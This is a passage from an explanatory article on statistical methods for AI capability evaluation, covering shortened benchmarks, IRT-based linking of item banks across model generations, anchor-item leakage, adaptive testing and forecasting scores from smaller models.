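Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar the target models were to the source models. Two models that each get 80% of items right would agree on 68% of items by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Almost every method except plain random sampling made larger errors on models less similar to the sources. For Random-Sampling-Learn, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. These methods can therefore misestimate a new model that fails different items from its predecessors, even if its total score is ordinary.

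The IRT-based methods degraded less than the regressions. GP-IRT's error rose from 3.3 to 4.7 points, about the same as random sampling. These results depend on how much stronger the target models are than the calibration models, and the next frontier model may exceed them by much more than the top 30% of an existing collection does.

An evaluator with a tight budget can gain from a learned method when the new model is similar to the calibration models. In that setting, Zhang and colleagues report an average error of 2.7 points for Random-Search-Learn with 50 items, against 3.3 for random sampling with 100. These results don't support their claim that random sampling with twice as many items beats every method even between similar models, though the claim does hold for stronger targets.

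### Why the corrected average still helps

The exception in the harder condition is *augmented inverse propensity weighting* (AIPW), which Zhang and colleagues adapted from other areas of statistics. Its error rose only from 3.3 to 4.0 points, and it beat the random average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks.

AIPW starts with a random subset and the new model's actual average on it. It then uses the source models to estimate whether that subset happened to be easier or harder than the rest of the benchmark. For each new model, it fits a regression on the items that the model has taken, predicting the new model's result on an item from the source models' results on the same item. The estimate is

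score = average on the subset + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction on the other items − average prediction on the subset)

Here n is the number of items taken and N is the size of the benchmark. Suppose a new model passes 40 of 50 random items from a benchmark of 1,000. The regression predicts an average of 80% on those 50 and 74% on the others, because the source models scored lower on the others. The estimated score is 80 + 0.95 × (74 − 80), or 74.3%.

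If the predictions are all 10 points too low, the error cancels because both averages contain it. If the source models are useless for prediction, the regression tends to predict the same value for every item, so the correction shrinks towards zero and the method returns roughly the random average. The overall level comes from the new model's own answers, and the source models affect only the adjustment for an unrepresentative subset.

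The gain depends on the correlation ρ between predicted and actual results. AIPW can reduce the variance of the random average by up to ρ²/(1 + n/N). With a correlation of 0.5 and n/N = 0.05, the maximum reduction is 24%, which lowers the typical error by 13%. For stronger models, the average gain was 12.6% with 50 items and 2.3% with 200, partly because a larger subset of a small benchmark leaves fewer items to predict.

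AIPW's protection depends on selecting items at random. If the builder chose the 50 items because they separated small models well, they aren't a fair sample of the benchmark, and AIPW doesn't correct for this. A developer who wants to use AIPW on future models should keep the full battery and draw items from it at random.

### Newer compression methods

Work in 2026 has improved shortened batteries more for models similar to the calibration models than for stronger ones. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) choose items that are informative about the total score but don't repeat one another, then predict the total with a regression that can also use combinations of answers. With 30 source models, their method was more accurate than earlier ones on a range of pass-or-fail benchmarks. They sampled the source models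 from ten score bands to cover the full range of scores.

Bowyer and colleagues' method tends to choose items of medium difficulty for the source models. It also predicts scores that are too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest, as regression towards an average would suggest. They advise against using their subsets on models much better or worse than the source models, because such models may pass or fail every selected item. When they predicted stronger models' scores from weaker ones, an AIPW-type correction did best. When they held out whole model families instead, their own method generally stayed ahead, but by a smaller margin. Predicting scores for a new family of ordinary ability therefore seems easier than predicting them for a more capable model.

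*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, called BestRand. It draws a large random pool of items and runs five existing models, called probes, on the pool. It then draws 128 random subsets from the pool and keeps the one where the probes' average scores are closest to their averages on the whole pool. The new model's estimated score is its average on that subset. The probes help to avoid an unrepresentative subset, but BestRand doesn't use them to predict the new model's score.

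Ling and colleagues built subsets with low-scoring models and applied them to high-scoring ones. The average error was 1.74 points for BestRand, 2.02 for random sampling, 2.46 for tinyBenchmarks and 5.63 for anchor points. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, because the benchmarks and subset sizes differ. BestRand's error was about 14% lower than random sampling's, an improvement similar to AIPW's. Choosing probes only from the low end of the score range worked worse than spreading them across it, which puts a builder who has only small models at a disadvantage.

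Their analysis also explains why a random subset can be wrong for many models at once. Models tend to fail the same items, so a subset that is unusually easy for one is usually easy for the others. In a simplified version where every pair of models has the same correlation ρ between item scores, the standard deviation of this shared error is

s = c × σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

Here c depends on the size of the subset, σ is the standard deviation of the item scores and M is the number of models. For 50 items out of 1,000, with σ² = 0.2 and ρ = 0.4, the shared error is 4.2 percentage points with ten models, and testing more models can't reduce it below 3.9.

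A shortened battery can look excellent when its builder checks only rankings, because a four-point error shared by all the models leaves their order mostly intact. It therefore makes sense to run the full battery on the new model when its score is near a safety threshold, even if a short version was good enough for the checkpoints.

Even a perfect compression method can only reproduce the score on the full battery. If a model at θ = 4 would pass nearly all of the original items, a subset that predicts its full-battery score exactly still can't distinguish it from a model at θ = 5.

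## Keeping scores on one scale as items and models are replaced

Telling a model at θ = 4 from one at θ = 5 takes harder items. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) give an example in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*: Claude Opus and Qwen Plus scored 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but differed by over 20% on a harder successor, SuperGPQA. A battery that stays useful across several generations of models will therefore keep gaining hard items and losing easy ones.

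Raw scores stop being comparable when items are replaced, because a model that passes 60% of the new items may be better than an older model that passed 85% of the old ones. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated this with eight invented security products that faced different subsets of six types of attack. Ranking the products by average success gave a correlation of only 0.81 with their true order, and one product that had mostly faced sophisticated attacks fell from second place to fifth. A two-parameter IRT model recovered the true order, but the simulation favored it because Kang had generated the data from a model of the same form. At least three products also faced each type of attack. Without some overlap of this kind, no statistical method can compare the scores.

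### How school tests handle it

Schools have a similar problem when they want to follow children's progress from grade to grade. A test that suits eight-year-olds is far too easy for 13-year-olds, so each grade gets its own test, and neighbouring grades share some items. Test designers use the shared items to put all the grades' results on one scale, a method called *vertical scaling*. *Equating* is stricter, and makes scores interchangeable between two versions of a test built to the same specification. A battery that gains harder items for stronger models is more like the series of grade tests, so its old and new scores can be placed on one scale but aren't interchangeable.

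Separate calibrations need linking because the ability scale has no natural zero or unit. If θ is a model's ability in the new calibration, its ability on the old scale is Aθ + B, where A stretches the scale and B shifts it. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) explains that test designers commonly find A and B by matching curves. They plot the chance of success on each shared item, or *anchor item*, against ability in each calibration, then choose the A and B that bring the two sets of curves closest together. These methods go back to Haebara (1980) and Stocking and Lord (1983), and Kolen and Brennan cover them in their textbook on linking.

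Jewsbury and colleagues applied Haebara's method to the Duolingo English Test, whose items change constantly. They calibrated four quarters of data separately, linked them, and compared the results with a single analysis of all the data. The item locations from the two analyses correlated at 0.998. Each quarter had hundreds of thousands of test-takers, whereas an AI evaluator may have only a hundred models. But the evaluator can give this year's items to last year's models, which, unlike students, have not changed since they were first tested. Scores can therefore be linked through shared models as well as shared items.

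### A link through three anchor items

Suppose a builder calibrates a battery on small models and sets their average ability to 0. Later, the builder calibrates a harder battery on stronger models and again sets the average to 0. The two batteries share three anchor items.

| Anchor item | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty in the new calibration | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.5 | −2.2 | 1.7 |
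| Second | 0.5 | −1.2 | 1.7 |
| Third | 1.5 | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| Average | 0.5 | −1.2 | 1.7 |

The anchors haven't changed, but they look easier in the new calibration because zero now stands for a stronger average model. *Mean linking* sets the shift B to the difference between the two averages, 0.5 − (−1.2) = 1.7, and assumes the unit is the same (A = 1). A new model with an ability of 1.5 in the new calibration is therefore at 1.5 + 1.7 = 3.2 on the old scale.

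Suppose the third anchor leaked into the new models' training data, making it 1.2 easier for them. Its difficulty in the new calibration falls from −0.2 to −1.4, the average falls to −1.6, and the shift rises to 2.1. The same new model now scores 3.6, and every other new model's score is also inflated by 0.4. Their order doesn't change, so the error goes unnoticed until someone compares them with older models or an old threshold.

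The builder could find the fault here because the leaked anchor implies a shift of 2.9, while the other two imply 1.7. Using the median shift instead of the average would give the right answer. Jewsbury and colleagues use a similar safeguard. They drop the 10% of anchors that fit a provisional link worst, refit the link up to five times, and then use a matching rule that gives outliers less weight. Such methods fail when most anchors have changed. If two of the three had leaked, the median would be 2.9 and the one sound anchor would look faulty.

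Estimating the unit as well can make the error much larger. *Mean–sigma linking* sets A to the ratio of the anchors' spread on the old scale to their spread in the new calibration. With the leaked third anchor, A is about 1.9 and the new model's score is 6.4 instead of 3.2. An error in the unit distorts scores more the farther they are from the anchors, and this model's ability is above the difficulty of every anchor, as a frontier model's often will be.

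More anchors help if leaks are rare. One leaked item among 30 would cause an error of only 0.04. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues found in *Growing Pains* that using the most discriminating items as anchors led to substantially larger errors than using anchors that represent the full range of difficulty and discrimination. Low DIF between existing model families isn't enough to qualify an item as an anchor. Zheng and Yang describe the items they selected on that basis as a subset for scoring, not as anchors for linking successive versions of a test.

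### Errors along a chain of links

Over six generations of models, a battery needs five links. If each has the same leak, the false gains add up to 2.0 units. The evaluator would report 10.5 units of progress instead of the true 8.5, an overstatement of about 24%.

Random errors partly cancel, so they grow more slowly. Suppose each anchor's estimated difficulty has a standard error of 0.3 in each calibration. With three anchors, one link then has a standard error of about 0.24, and a chain of k independent links has √k times as much, or 0.55 for five links. Using 30 anchors reduces the five-link error to 0.17, but if a third of them have leaked, the leaks still add a false 0.4 at each link.

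The evaluator has to link the sixth generation to the first through the chain of generations between them, because nearly every sixth-generation model would pass any item that suited the first generation, and first-generation models would fail nearly all the newest items.

Habba and colleagues tested whether errors build up in practice. Their method, *fixed-parameter calibration*, keeps the values of existing anchors unchanged and estimates only those of the new items. They used the results of 395 models on six benchmarks and 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, adding one benchmark or subject at a time. With 100 anchors from each, they predicted models' full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points, and the error didn't grow as more were added. However, they added the datasets in random order, so later ones weren't systematically harder. They also worked from existing results, so no anchor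 could leak between steps. On the six benchmarks, the method needed about 100 calibration models to be reliable.

### Choosing items from a fixed bank

One way to postpone all this is to start with a bank of items wide enough for many generations and give each model only the items that suit it. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* tests this approach, called Fluid Benchmarking. The researchers fitted the two-parameter model to 102 language models' results, separately for each of six benchmarks. To test a new model, the evaluator then does the following:

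1. Give the model a first item, which is the same for every model.
2. Estimate its ability from its answers so far, with the item values held fixed.
3. Choose the unused item with the most information at that ability, which usually means a discriminating item that the model has about an even chance of passing.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out or the estimate is precise enough.

Two models' scores are comparable even if the models take entirely different items, because the items already share a scale. This assumes that the bank's item parameters hold for the new model, that a single ability accounts for performance on each benchmark, and that the bank has items with difficulty near the model's ability.

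The researchers tried the method on six models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, at 61 to 94 checkpoints each. To check validity, they used each result to predict the model's rank on a different benchmark of the same capability. With ten random items scored as a percentage, the prediction was wrong by 20.0 places on average. Scoring random items by estimated ability reduced this to 14.1, and choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 items, the gain nearly vanished (9.1 places against 8.3). Adaptive selection also made scores much steadier from one checkpoint to the next and almost never chose a mislabelled MMLU question.

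The method is weakest for a model that is better than all 102 calibration models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* acknowledges that items no calibration model solved all get, in effect, the same maximum difficulty. Suppose the bank has 20 such items, each with a nominal difficulty of 4. An evaluator testing a strong model soon reaches them, and if the model passes ten, its estimated ability is about 4, even if the items' true difficulty is 6. These items are also the most likely to be broken without anyone noticing. The suggested remedy is to refit the bank regularly with new models' results, but each refit is a new calibration that the evaluator still has to link to the old one.

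### Writing new items at the edge of a model's ability

Wang and colleagues' method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation (DBE), extends the item bank when a model goes beyond its range. They built four banks, which test refusal of harmful requests, willingness to answer harmless ones, instruction-following under constraints, and resistance to *sycophancy* (giving in to a user who is wrong). They calibrated the banks on nine open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

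Each item combines a simple request with up to three "skills" that make it harder, such as a role-play frame or a length limit. Every calibration model tries every item 40 times. The builder keeps an item if at least one calibration model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time, and estimates the difficulties with the one-parameter item response model. The kept items serve as anchors, and a new model first takes an adaptive test on them.

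If a new model's ability falls outside the calibration models' range, an automated search tries new combinations of requests and skills. It scores each by 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the new model's pass rate, so items that the model passes half the time score highest. The search stops after finding about 50 items near that pass rate. The evaluator then runs the nine calibration models on these items and, holding those models' abilities fixed, estimates the items' difficulties from the results. Finally, the evaluator estimates the new model's ability again.

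Here the calibration models link the new items to the old ones, which assumes that both sets measure the same thing and that all items discriminate equally. Within the calibrated range, the scale was fairly stable. Leaving out any one of the nine models and re-estimating its ability using item difficulties from the other eight changed the estimate by at most 0.08. But item difficulties moved 2.5 to 3.6 times as much as sampling error alone would explain, so the one-parameter model doesn't fit perfectly.

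Wang and colleagues also tested five models from other families. The table shows the six out-of-range cases for which they report complete results. The adaptive columns use only the anchors chosen in the adaptive test, and the other columns use the whole bank.

| Test and new model | Range of calibration models | Before, adaptive | Before, all anchors | After new items, adaptive | After new items, all anchors |
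|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harm: Falcon-H1R-7B | −0.76 to 1.05 | 4.91 | 3.60 | 3.12 | 3.28 |
| Refusing harm: phi-4 | −0.76 to 1.05 | 2.76 | 2.19 | 2.80 | 2.26 |
| Refusing harm: Phi-4-reasoning-plus | −0.76 to 1.05 | 2.11 | 1.78 | 2.01 | 1.79 |
| Answering harmless requests: Falcon-H1R-7B | −1.27 to 0.81 | −1.81 | −2.20 | −2.34 | −2.22 |
| Following constraints: Falcon-H1R-7B | −1.25 to 0.96 | 1.28 | 1.38 | 1.99 | 1.76 |
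| Resisting sycophancy: Phi-4-reasoning-plus | −2.44 to 2.18 | 1.78 | 3.13 | 2.35 | 2.96 |

The new items brought the two estimates closer together in most cases, and for Falcon-H1R-7B's refusals they reduced the gap from 1.31 to 0.16. But the final estimates still differ by 0.12 to 0.61, although no reported standard error exceeds 0.05. Those standard errors treat the item difficulties as known, so they probably leave out most of the uncertainty. In the last row, the first adaptive estimate, 1.78, is inside the calibrated range, but the estimate from all the anchors is well above that range. A rule that starts the search only when the adaptive estimate is outside the range would have missed this model.

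The five models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and none was a frontier model. Most scored outside the range because of how readily they refuse or give in, not because they were exceptionally capable. On the only capability test in the table, one model scored just above the range.

The method would not measure the difficulty of new items well if the new model were much stronger than the calibration models. Falcon-H1R-7B's final refusal estimate is about 2.2 units above that of the best calibration model, so the best calibration model should pass an item at Falcon's level about 10% of the time, or four times in 40 attempts. If the gap were five units, it would pass such an item only 0.7% of the time and would fail all 40 attempts about 76% of the time. The other eight calibration models would do even worse. The evaluator would know that the new items were hard but not how hard, and would need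 to add progressively stronger calibration models.

### Linking whole benchmarks through shared models

Evaluators often have only total scores, and benchmarks that share no items. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link such benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. Epoch AI uses their approach, with updated data, for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Their formula has the same form as the two-parameter model, with a whole benchmark in place of an item:

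score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope.

Suppose an old benchmark has difficulty D = 0 and α is 1 throughout. A model that scores 88% on it has a capability of about 2. If the same model scores 27% on a new benchmark, its capability is about one unit below the new benchmark's difficulty, so the new benchmark has D = 3. A newer model that scores 73% on the new benchmark has a capability of 4, even if it was never tested on the old one.

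Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, after excluding models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They set the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index uses a different scale. *Frontier Lag* (2026) gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on it as 130 and GPT-5's as 150.

The method assumes that one number describes a model's capability, that enough models have scores on both old and new benchmarks, and that each of those models is equally capable on both. Some of Ho and colleagues' data come from outside sources that ran models with different harnesses. If a model run on both benchmarks had better tools on the new one, the new benchmark would look easier than it is.

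The fit is good for such a simple model. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation in scores on average, and capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

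Most available models score close to zero on the newest benchmarks, and in that range a small difference in score has a large effect on a benchmark's estimated difficulty. In the example, if the shared model had scored 28% instead of 27%, the new benchmark's difficulty would change by 0.05, whereas the difference between 1% and 2% would change it by 0.7. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high. If so, a frontier model evaluated mainly on those benchmarks would probably look more capable than it is until there were enough strong models to correct the estimates.

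### An audit of two links

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked whether public records up to 12 August 2026 can support claims about the pace of AI progress. The audit covers 62 selected systems and 12 benchmark versions. For two pairs of old and new versions, Costa used models that had taken both to test whether adding a constant was enough to convert old scores to new ones. If it is, plotting new scores against old ones on the chosen scale gives a line with a slope of 1.

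METR replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon measurements with version 1.1 in January 2026, and seven systems have results on both. When the new results are plotted against the old on logarithmic scales, the fitted line has a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Four doublings on the old version, a sixteenfold increase, would correspond to a roughly 28-fold increase on the new one. Someone who joined the two series with a constant shift would mistake part of that difference for faster progress. Correcting for the slope is possible but imprecise. For a model four doublings beyond the point where the line is best known, uncertainty in the slope alone allows estimates that differ by a factor of almost three.

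For MMLU and MMLU-Pro, with six shared systems, the slope depended on the scale. It was 0.976 on the log-odds scale that IRT uses, 1.312 for raw percentages and 1.984 for their logarithms. The log-odds slope is close to 1, but its interval is wide, from 0.793 to 1.159. Costa calculates that a slope had to differ from 1 by about 25% for both comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 23 to 31 shared systems. These calculations assume that the noise and spread of scores stay the same, so choosing systems with a wider range of ability could reduce the number needed.

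Costa's regressions are simple and treat the old scores as free of error, which usually makes a slope look too small. Of the 71 substantive measurements counted in the audit, 73% came from one programme, METR's time horizons. A fault in METR's tasks or methods could affect all of those results, and there are few independent series to check them against.

### One scale or several?

More fundamentally, linked tests may not measure the same thing. Arithmetic for eight-year-olds and algebra for 13-year-olds are both "mathematics", but scores at the two ends of a common scale may reflect different skills. Costa raises the same problem with MMLU-Pro, which changed the questions, the answer options and the amount of reasoning required. He therefore recommends reporting a portfolio of measurements rather than a single score. In the invented security battery, old items might test whether a model can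 find one programming error, and new ones whether it can keep a plan going for two days. Linking them would still produce a score on the common scale, even if the two skills were barely related.

Sometimes the data show that two scales don't match. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared how people and language models rate comments on items such as sentiment, respect and dehumanisation. The researchers shifted the human scale so that the "sentiment" item had the same difficulty on both. "Hate speech" was still relatively easier on the models' scale, and "dehumanize" relatively harder, enough to change their rank in difficulty. A constant shift can't change the order of items, so choosing a different anchor wouldn't have removed the mismatch. The case against a single scale is stronger for safety benchmarks, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their eight benchmarks reflect three separate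 abilities.

Defenders of linking reply that it doesn't have to be perfect. Jewsbury and colleagues say that expecting every anchor to behave identically in each calibration is unrealistic and unnecessary for valid comparisons. Their method needs the anchors to behave consistently only as a group. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, note that a few underlying abilities often explain language models' results well enough, and argue for judging a framework by how efficiently it lets people predict performance. An evaluator can test a link this way by predicting some existing models' scores on the new items from their results on the old ones. Large errors would suggest that the new items need their own scale.

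Whether an approximate link is good enough depends on the use. *Frontier Lag*, which audits how academic papers represent AI capabilities, found that replacing the Epoch Capabilities Index with another index did not change the direction of its first two results. Finer claims, such as that progress suddenly accelerated, are less secure. Ho and colleagues used their scale to look for such accelerations, and their method falsely detected one in 38% of simulations that had none.

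In the example with the leaked anchor, a false increase of 0.4 wouldn't change the conclusion that a model at 3.2 is far ahead of the small models around 0. It would matter if the developer required extra safeguards above 3.5, because the model would appear at 3.6. When a score is near a threshold, the developer would do better to look at which of the hardest items the model passed, since that evidence doesn't depend on the link.

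## Predicting a large model's scores from smaller models

Every method of linking or shortening a battery needs some answers from the target model. Developers often want a score sooner, before they pay for a training run or while there is still time to write harder items and tighten security. That score has to be a forecast, based on other models' results and an assumption about how scores change with size. In the security-battery example, the forecast was 117 to 131 passes, and the model's measured score was 129.

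### From computation to loss to score

Most forecasts have two steps. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its *loss* is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. The forecaster first fits a curve from training computation to loss, then another from loss to task score. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use these two formulas:

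L(C) = A/C^α + E

score(L) = a/(1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))) + b

C is the computation, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, and A and α set how fast the loss falls towards E. In the second formula, b is the score from guessing, a is how far the score can rise above b, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway through that rise, and k is the steepness of the rise (negative, because scores rise as loss falls).

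The table shows an invented test with four answer options. It uses A = 0.9, α = 0.15, E = 0.6, a = 0.75, b = 0.25, k = −20 and L₀ = 0.95.

| Computation (smallest model = 1) | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 25.0% |
| 10 | 1.24 | 25.2% |
| 100 | 1.05 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 0.83 | 94% |

The loss falls in every row, but the two smallest models score no better than chance. If L₀ were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the second model's expected score would fall from 25.2% to 25.1%, and the fourth's from 74% to 55%. On 1,000 questions, a score near 25% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The forecaster therefore can't tell from the two small models' scores which curve is right.

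Computation predicts a model's loss more dependably than it predicts the model's scores on specific capabilities. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) described scaling laws for loss as well established and the evidence on specific capabilities as less conclusive, and later work has mostly supported this.

A forecaster can also use latent ability instead of loss, since it also changes steadily with computation. *Item Response Scaling Laws* predicts the score by averaging the IRT curves for all the items. This keeps easy and hard items separate, but it requires first estimating the items' difficulties from other models' answers.

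### Ten steps in a row

A low score is even less informative when a task has many steps and the grader gives credit only for finishing. If a task needs ten correct steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 11% of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). The completion rate rises to 35% at 90% per step, 60% at 95%, and 90% at 99%.

When per-step success rates are low, even large improvements don't show up in whole-task scores. Going from 30% to 50% per step raises success on the whole task from 0.0006% to 0.1%. On 50 such tasks, the weaker model would almost certainly pass none, and the stronger one would pass none about 95% of the time.

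Counting completed steps would reveal the improvement, which is one reason to report the average number completed, as AISI did for its simulated network attack (22 out of 32). But the calculation assumes that steps are equally hard and independent, and that a model never recovers from a mistake, so a model that checks its own work can do better than calculated. If nine steps are easy and no small model manages the tenth, partial credit on the nine doesn't help predict when a larger model will finish the task.

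### Are sudden gains real?

The dispute over abrupt improvement began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and held that extrapolating from small models could not have predicted it. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the reported jumps came from the choice of metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts their argument that a model's probability of reasoning correctly can rise smoothly while an all-or-nothing score stays flat and then rises sharply, much as in the ten-step example. Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

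Sparse data can also make scores appear to jump. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) point out in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that with only five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a steep but smooth curve looks like a break. They tested dozens of models on four tasks that the 2022 paper had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, and found smooth S-shaped curves.

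The best evidence on the other side is that some continuous measures also change abruptly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored training checkpoints on MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval, using the probability given to the right answer and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities. On both measures, as on accuracy, scores began to improve only once pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes experiments by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into web text. How much the models learned from the biographies changed abruptly with model size and with the proportion of biographies, and the change was visible in the loss itself.

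*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers an explanation for how scores can jump between model sizes even when average performance improves steadily. In its experiments, many models were trained on addition, with only the random seed changed, and tested on longer problems than those in training. At many sizes, the models fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. Suppose the groups score 90% and 5%, and the share of runs in the high group rises from 20% to 50% to 80% over three sizes. The average rises steadily, from 22% to 48% to 73%. But a developer who trains one model per size would see a jump whenever a run landed in the high group after one in the low group. Frontier developers can't afford to train a flagship model ten times with different seeds, so a forecast for such a task should give the probability of each group rather than the average, which is a score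 no single model would get.

The survey reports an objection to this debate from Krakauer and colleagues, who argue that no performance curve, smooth or abrupt, can show emergence without an account of the mechanism inside the network. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt. If Lu and colleagues are right, a small model's failure may depend heavily on how the evaluator prompted it.

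The choice of metric explains some of the jumps, but not all. This helps forecasters less than either side's arguments might suggest, because a smooth curve like the one in the table can still be unpredictable from its flat part. Replotting a jump with a smoother metric doesn't make it harmless either, because the all-or-nothing score is what matters if an attacker benefits only from a finished intrusion.

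### Using many weak models to predict strong ones

Ruan and colleagues got more points on the curve by using public models from many families instead of training their own. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families and found that three underlying capabilities accounted for about 97% of the variation in the scores. Within a family, the main capability rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of computation. Families differed in how much capability they got from the same computation, so capability predicted scores on harder tasks much better than computation did.

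*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* fitted curves to 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama-2-7B and used them to predict the scores of 30 others. For the arithmetic tasks, it cut the limit to a quarter of that because too many of the weaker models were already near-perfect. It also predicted GPT-4's results on two tests of *agents*, models that act over many rounds, from models that scored well below it. The paper published its fitted curves in May 2024. By September, twenty newer models had appeared, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the curves also predicted their scores well.

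This is probably the strongest success in the older literature, but it requires testing the target model first. The method predicts a model's score on a hard test from its scores on easy ones, so an evaluator needs the finished model or at least a checkpoint. The evaluator also needs easy tests that the new model hasn't saturated, and several of the ones Ruan and colleagues used, such as GSM8K and HellaSwag, are now too easy for frontier models. Repeating the exercise today would mean replacing them, which raises the linking problem again.

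### What makes a small model's result informative

Since 2025, much of the work has been on whether the set of training data that gives better results on small models, out of two a developer is choosing between, also gives better results on a larger one. This question is narrower, and researchers can check it more thoroughly.

Magnusson and colleagues tested how well small models predict which training text is best for a larger one. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 collections of text, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. For each of the 300 pairs of collections, they checked whether the collection that produced the higher-scoring model at a small size also did so at 1 billion parameters. The share of pairs where the two results agree is called *decision accuracy*. Ranking the collections by the scores of 150-million-parameter models gave a decision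 accuracy of about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing, and used roughly 2% of the computation needed to train the large model. None of eight methods that extrapolated a curve through several sizes did better for the same computation, even though a ranking at one size can never predict that one collection will overtake another.

Results varied widely between tests around this average. ARC Easy gave useful rankings with 100,000 times less computation than the target, while BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gave almost none until the models were as large as the target. Replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct answer raised decision accuracy on two coding tests from about chance to 80%, but it didn't help on two maths tests. For models close to the target size, accuracy was the better guide.

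*Signal and Noise* gives a way to tell good tests from bad ones before training the large model. Its *signal* is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and its *noise* is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, each divided by the average score. If 25 small models score between 30% and 36% and a typical model's standard deviation is 0.5 points, the signal-to-noise ratio is 12; if the standard deviation is 2 points, the ratio is 3. Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, whereas neither signal nor noise was much use alone. When the researchers used smaller models to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's actual scores, the errors also tended to be larger on tests where that model's own score was noisier (a correlation of 0.65).

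A battery builder could use the ratio to choose items, and *Signal and Noise* found subsets that improved predictions, some with fewer than half the items. But a ratio computed on small models favours items that suit small models. Choosing items by their correlation with the total score has the same problem.

Predictions may be inaccurate because the small models were poorly tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are unusually sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying four settings at each size revealed no scaling law, trying 64 revealed a clear but imprecise one, and getting an accurate one took 256. A builder who relies on other people's small models can't retune them. If their developers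 tuned them carelessly, some of the apparent gain from size comes from larger models being easier to tune.

#### rBridge

Reasoning tests are the hardest case for small models. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy gradually fell during training, while larger models improved steadily on the same data. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with rBridge, a method that doesn't require the small model to solve any problems.

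A frontier model writes out its reasoning for each problem. The evaluator then computes −log p for each token of that text, where p is the probability the small model assigns to the token, as in pre-training. This suits a small model because it learned to predict ordinary running text. The evaluator also gives each token a weight between 0 and 1, based on the frontier model's confidence in it, so that incidental formatting counts for less. If the small model gives a token a probability of 0.1, −log p is 2.3, so the token adds 2.3 to the total at a weight of 1 and 0.46 at a weight of 0.2.

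Koh and colleagues tried it on the 25 collections from DataDecide, with models of under 100 million parameters standing in for one of 1.2 billion. Decision accuracy reached 80.8%, and rBridge needed between 100 and 733 times less computation than other measures to reach the same accuracy. They then used a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the scores of 13- and 32-billion-parameter models on six tests:

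| Larger model | Average error using the small model's own score | Average error using rBridge |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 3.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 13 billion, after fine-tuning (four tests) | 4.4 points | 1.3 points |
| 32 billion parameters | 19.8 points | 1.5 points |

Most of the gain comes from using the frontier model's reasoning as the text. Without the weights, the error for the 13-billion-parameter model was 1.5 points instead of 1.4.

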